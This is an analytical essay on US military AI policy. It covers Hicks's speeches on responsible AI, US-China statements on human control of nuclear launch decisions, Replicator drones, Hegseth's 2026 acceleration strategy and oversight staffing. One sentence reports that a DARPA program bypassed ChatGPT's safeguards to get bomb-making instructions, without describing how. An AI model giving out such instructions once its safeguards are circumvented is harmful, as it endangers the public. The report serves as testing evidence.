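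The statement agreed in Lima covers less than the American promise of 2022. It refers to the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not to the warnings and advice that inform it or the orders that follow. It also does not define "human control". The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes a minimum that the statement does not require: decision-makers should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to question its assumptions, and have the time and authority to disregard it.

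The statement seems to have led to little action. Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (updated 19 November 2026) found it unclear whether either country had taken any steps in line with it. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) was more favorable, calling the statement helpful because it eased concern that major powers might automate launch decisions. Both assessments can be right, because the statement could ease that concern without either government changing its procedures.

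The evidence linking the statement to Hicks is circumstantial. The Pentagon had published a broader version of the promise in 2022, and she had publicly pressed China on the subject in 2023. But Shanahan, who knows the department well, describes the statement as an agreement between the two presidents and does not credit her or the Pentagon. It is fair to conclude that Hicks argued for something China later partly accepted, but there is no evidence so far that her argument persuaded China.

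### Positions in 2026

The second Trump administration has kept the nuclear pledge even though it stopped convening the states that endorsed the Political Declaration. In its report to the 2026 NPT review conference, the United States pledged to keep "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026) quotes the report. The passage omits the phrase "all actions critical to" from the earlier wording, so it is less clear how many steps require a person.

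In 2024 Congress also made it US policy that AI must not weaken the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when forces execute the President's decisions. This makes the promise more durable, because a later president cannot simply drop a policy that Congress has enacted. But the principle concerns execution, so it does not settle how much AI may shape the warning or advice a president receives.

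The US military's use of AI is growing. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data. He did not suggest that AI would control a launch. But interpreting data helps inform decisions, and that is the stage at which it is hardest to tell whether a human is really in control.

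Russia, which had reportedly been reluctant to negotiate a shared commitment among the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT, declared in its report to the review conference in May 2026 that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its handling of nuclear weapons. This wording resembles the American position but is vaguer than requiring a person for every critical action. China's clearest commitment remains the sentence agreed in Lima.

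All these governments are much less willing to let the United Nations set the terms. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In this resolution, member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, and urged nuclear powers to publish policies explaining how they would ensure it. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, including France and Britain, whose own promise it quotes.

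Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States and Russia had already voted against the resolution in committee. He connected the American vote to the Trump administration's broader objection to global governance of AI. The votes suggest that the nuclear powers would rather promise human control themselves than explain to others how they maintain it, though voting no did not necessarily mean opposing human control.

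Campaigners want binding rules. In July 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and staff of leading AI companies, met near Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war. Their *Rome Declaration* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026) rejects letting an automated system make the final decision to launch. It also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems, and for regular reviews of whether anyone could use AI to manipulate those systems. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) describes the participants and their proposals. The declaration binds no government, and a treaty would have to define "reckless" and overcome the verification problem.

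Its call to lengthen decision time may be more useful in the near term. The participants urged governments to lower alert levels and move away from launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles before incoming ones can destroy them. A president with an hour to decide, rather than six minutes, could ask where a warning came from and wait for other evidence. Lin similarly argues that the danger from AI depends on which nuclear forces it supports. Missiles in silos are vulnerable to a first strike, so a country without them would have less reason to act on an uncertain alarm. Either change would make human control more meaningful, but both involve disputes about nuclear strategy that long predate modern AI.

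The United States and China took a small step in September 2026. Xi urged President Trump at the White House to keep AI in general "under human control," while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If these channels work in a nuclear crisis, they could give a leader another way to check whether an alarm is real.

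On 19 November Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but Croucher's summary of the three leaders' joint declaration in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) lists no commitment on AI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin acknowledged afterward that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

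## An example for allies and a contrast with China

In four speeches between November 2023 and October 2024, Hicks presented the Pentagon's conduct as a reason for other countries to follow the United States on military AI. She argued that responsible AI earns the trust of the people who use it, and that allies and companies were already using the Pentagon's guidance. She said shared democratic values united these partners and set them apart from China. She concluded that those values would help the United States win, and that it needed both speed and safety.

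### Trust and the Pentagon's toolkits

Hicks told a forum on responsible AI on 29 October 2024 that AI "will only be used and effective where it is trusted and trustworthy." A system is trusted when soldiers rely on it, but trustworthy only if it deserves that reliance. Training and official reassurance can raise trust in software that still makes serious mistakes, and automation bias adds to the danger. Responsible AI therefore has to make soldiers doubt bad systems as well as accept good ones. Hicks said the Pentagon's AI was "more resilient and effective than ever" but gave no test results, though a welcoming address of a few minutes would not usually include them.

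In the same speech she said that many outside the department, including other US agencies, allies and "leading tech companies," were using its guidelines, toolkits and apps. She did not name the allies or companies.

There is better evidence that other countries share the Pentagon's wording than that they share its tools. NATO and the states that endorsed the Political Declaration adopted language close to the Pentagon's five principles. But those principles predate Hicks's tenure, so she deserves credit for keeping and promoting them, not for creating them.

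Allies had at least seen the Pentagon's toolkit at the Maryland meeting. But an ally could know about a checklist, or even fill it in, and still accept a weapon that fails it. Hicks gave no example of an ally that had delayed or redesigned a system after using the toolkit.

Common tools could still be useful to forces that fight together. Suppose an American unit receives target recommendations from an ally's software. If both countries record their tests in the same way, the Americans can check whether the ally tested the software at night, in cities or against decoys. Without such a record, they would have to trust the ally's assurances or repeat the tests. The allies must be willing to show each other their results, but they don't need to share deep political values.

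Technology companies' use of Pentagon guidance is weaker evidence of international leadership, because a company that wants Pentagon contracts has a commercial reason to follow the guidance whatever it thinks of the ethics.

### Censorship and China's military

Hicks drew her sharpest contrast with China at a conference in Tampa on 5 March 2024. She said the two countries "take different approaches" to AI and that the American one reflected "our ethics and democratic values." As a military example, she said the United States always has a human responsible for the use of force. She added that US officials "don't use data and AI to censor, repress or disempower people," according to Nextgov's *Pentagon official says US values will outcompete Beijing in AI*. She used the same words that October.

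China's government censors its citizens on a vast scale, which is evidence of how the Communist Party governs at home. But censorship does not show how carefully the army has tested the target-recognition software its officers may rely on, or how much the army leaves to human judgment.

The comparison has some value. The Party controls both the censors and the armed forces, and Chinese journalists and courts cannot openly investigate a weapons program. Foreign governments therefore have less reason to believe Chinese assurances about military AI. This argument is narrower than the one Hicks made, because it concerns only whether outsiders can check what China does.

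Hicks's practical argument that unsafe systems are ineffective also weakens the contrast with China, because it applies equally to Chinese commanders. That argument could support norms that included China, while her appeal to democratic values was better suited to holding together a coalition without it.

China's official positions sound closer to American ones than Hicks's speeches suggested. In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, submitted to the weapons talks in Geneva, China urged major powers to develop the technology in a "prudent and responsible manner." Biden and Xi used the same phrase in Lima three years later. China also called for human control of weapons and asked countries not to seek absolute military advantage. That last request was awkward for the United States, which openly intended to stay ahead.

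China's position on autonomous weapons is much more permissive than it first appears. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" systems. Such a weapon would be lethal, operate without human control for its entire task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon with all five characteristics, and if all five are required, the ban would not cover a weapon that could be switched off.

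Hicks would have made a stronger case by comparing the detailed review procedure in Directive 3000.09 with the general aims in the Chinese papers, although the secrecy of the Pentagon's reviews limits even that comparison.

### Replicator and the denial of an arms race

Hicks repeatedly denied that the United States wanted an AI arms race. When she released the Pentagon's AI adoption strategy on 2 November 2023, she said the country did not seek one with China (Wang, *Pentagon unveils AI strategy to boost US 'decision advantage' in China competition*). On 21 February 2024, she said the country was not in an AI arms race with other nations (Clark, 2024, *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability*).

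In both speeches she also called for faster AI adoption and cited China as a reason. In November she said the Pentagon had to "keep doing more" given "the nature of strategic competition" with China, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon redefines its overarching plan to accelerate data and AI adoption* (2023). In Tampa she said the advantage would go to whichever country used AI "better, faster, smarter and safer," and that the American lead was "never guaranteed."

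These statements are compatible if an arms race means accumulating weapons for their own sake. Hicks said that AI would help commanders make faster and better decisions, and that this could deter a war. But two countries that each want only to deter the other can still enter an arms race if each treats the other's new weapons as a reason to build more.

Replicator, the drone program Hicks launched in 2023, shows how this could happen. It was meant to field thousands of "attritable" (cheap enough to lose in battle) autonomous systems, not all of them aircraft, within 18 to 24 months. Hicks told reporters that November that the program's operational goal was "to create dilemmas for China" and any other competitor, according to the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Media Round Table*.

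Suppose Chinese planners expect to meet thousands of American drones in a war over Taiwan. They might order more drones and faster software to coordinate them. The Pentagon could then cite those purchases as evidence that it needed another program like Replicator. An arms race could develop this way even if neither side wanted one, and a public denial from Washington would do little to slow it.

In a speech ten days before she left office, Hicks said the Pentagon's activities and messages should deter China and "not needlessly provoke Beijing into starting a war." She also urged both countries to work hard to avoid misreading each other, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Deputy Defense Secretary outlines plan tied to strategic competition with China*. That advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with promoting a program by describing the trouble it would cause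 Chinese planners.

Replicator was also a poor public example of responsible autonomy because outsiders could see little of it. Hicks promised to tell Congress which systems were chosen but would not promise to announce them publicly. Secrecy made military sense because China could study whatever the Pentagon revealed, but it also prevented foreign governments from seeing how the United States applied Directive 3000.09 to its best-known autonomy program. They could not even tell which systems would select their own targets, since a drone that steers itself may still leave that choice to a person.

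The program depended heavily on Hicks and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the officials pushing hardest for speed. They would look for whatever was delaying a promising system and, in her words, say "Take that barrier away." The obstacles she listed were in manufacturing, software design and requirements, and did not include the senior review of autonomous weapons, which was the main safety check. However, both officials held important powers over that review. The Vice Chairman was one of the reviewers, and Hicks could waive the review in an urgent case.

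### Whether speed and safety conflict

Hicks replied to such worries that safety makes systems effective. This is often true over the life of a weapon. A drone that fails in combat has to go back to its engineers, and troops who have seen it fail may refuse to use it again, so a few more months of testing could save time overall.

Testing a system before it enters service does take time, though, and the department sometimes accepted the delay. In 2023 Hicks said the Pentagon had found more than 180 ways in which generative AI, which produces text or images, could help the military. But The Washington Times (2024) reported that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to comply with the government's ethical rules. A program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and obtained instructions for making a bomb. Hicks's caution is good evidence that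 she meant what she said about safety. It also shows that safety and speed could conflict, at least for a while.

In February 2024, Hicks announced the first working version of CJADC2, a network that combines data from across the armed forces to help commanders decide faster. Teams had delivered it in six months, and she said it had proved reliable. For security reasons, she could not reveal where the military would use it or what for. This example is harder to judge because allies could see that the Pentagon had moved quickly but could not check whether it had been careful.

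### Hegseth's version of responsible AI

Pete Hegseth, who took over the department in 2025 and uses the title Secretary of War, abandoned the claim that the Pentagon could avoid the choice. In an AI strategy of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), he wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and called it an "AI arms race." He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is how closely an AI system does what people intend.

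Hegseth ordered that troops be able to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, whereas Hicks had judged most such systems too immature. Hegseth also told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and evaluation. A new board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy rather than a statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, although Hegseth did not mention the directive.

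He also changed the meaning of "responsible AI." In a speech at SpaceX that month, he defined it as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department uses securely and within the law. "Gone are the days of equitable AI," he said, arguing that diversity programs and "social justice infusions" would "constrain and confuse" the military's use of AI. He refused to use models "that won't allow you to fight wars," according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strategy accordingly bars models with ideological "tuning" and requires new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use."

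Part of this is reasonable. A commander needs accurate answers from software, including unwelcome ones. Having a lawful operation stopped halfway through by a company's terms of service would be dangerous. There is a serious case that an elected government, rather than a supplier, should decide what its armed forces may do.

But the definition leaves out most of what the Pentagon previously meant by the term. Under Hicks, the five principles added duties that the law does not clearly impose. The "equitable" principle, for example, called for reducing unintended bias. Image software that mistakes farmers for fighters because of their clothing is inaccurate, regardless of one's views on diversity programs. Testers could check for that error under the heading of truthfulness, but only if they have time.

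Hegseth did not formally abolish the older rules. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticized him for omitting the ethical principles but acknowledged that he had not explicitly withdrawn the department's policy on human control. It warned that commanders might now reinterpret or ignore that policy. An ally copying the American approach would have to choose between the five principles and a newer definition that omits most of them.

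The two administrations shared some aims. Hicks's 2023 strategy also promoted the rapid adoption of commercial AI and sought to remove policy barriers. Hegseth was franker than Hicks about the risks of speed, but he did not estimate them and gave little reason to think the department could control them.

Hegseth's rules also make Hicks's contrast with China harder to repeat. She had said in Tampa that the United States did not make innovation "toe the party line." Under Hegseth, the Pentagon was to develop benchmarks for models' objectivity and use them as a main criterion for buying models. A rule for military purchases is far milder than China's control of what its citizens can read, but Chinese diplomats can now point out that the U.S. government judges whether a company's model is ideologically acceptable.

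### The office responsible for the policy

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the division in charge of carrying out the Pentagon's responsible AI policy had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Hicks had ordered an implementation plan for the policy in 2021, and it was released in 2022. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

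Some of this began under Hicks, before the new administration took office. The working council she had set up to coordinate the policy stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not meet again until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organizing meetings. Because the council lapsed so easily, it was a weak basis for an international example even before Hegseth's strategy.

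GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, recommended that the Pentagon define the council's duties and how often it meets, and deal with the staff shortage. The report still described responsible AI as a way to put the five ethical principles into practice, although Hegseth had redefined the term nine months earlier. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Oliverio that responsible AI should count as "the same as operationally effective AI." Hicks had made almost the same argument three years earlier.

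The AI office as a whole also stopped reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary in August 2025, when the Pentagon moved it under the official in charge of research and engineering. Some analysts feared that this would bury AI work within the organization. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, said the move let the office act much more quickly, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The move may have sped up delivery, but a safety official who objects to a rushed project now has another layer to get through before reaching the Deputy Secretary.

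On 13 November 2026 the Department of War renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reproduced the department's promise that existing programs would continue "uninterrupted." In September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The change left existing AI regulations in place and did not mark a new technical milestone for the Pentagon.

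The loss of public information mattered more than the name. By late November the office's website listed only two leaders, and spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for following a battle and directing forces. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said that the identity of Maven's manager "isn't a minor detail" (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Hicks had promised that a human would always be responsible for the use of force. Maven's manager does not order strikes but is responsible for software that shapes them.

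### Hicks since leaving office

Hicks is now a senior fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center and also holds a post at Johns Hopkins University. She sits on a board and advises private companies, according to the Belfer Center's *Kathleen Hicks*, so she may have a commercial interest in some defense questions. She has continued to defend Replicator's methods in the history she wrote with Sherman.

In March 2026 Hicks said that the United States and China could agree on guidelines for AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China could agree on AI guidelines, says Hicks* (2026). This is more hopeful than the contrast with China she drew in Tampa, though it fits her practical argument that safe systems work better. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up that September gives her some support, but it is for talking after something has gone wrong and does not commit either military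 to shared rules.
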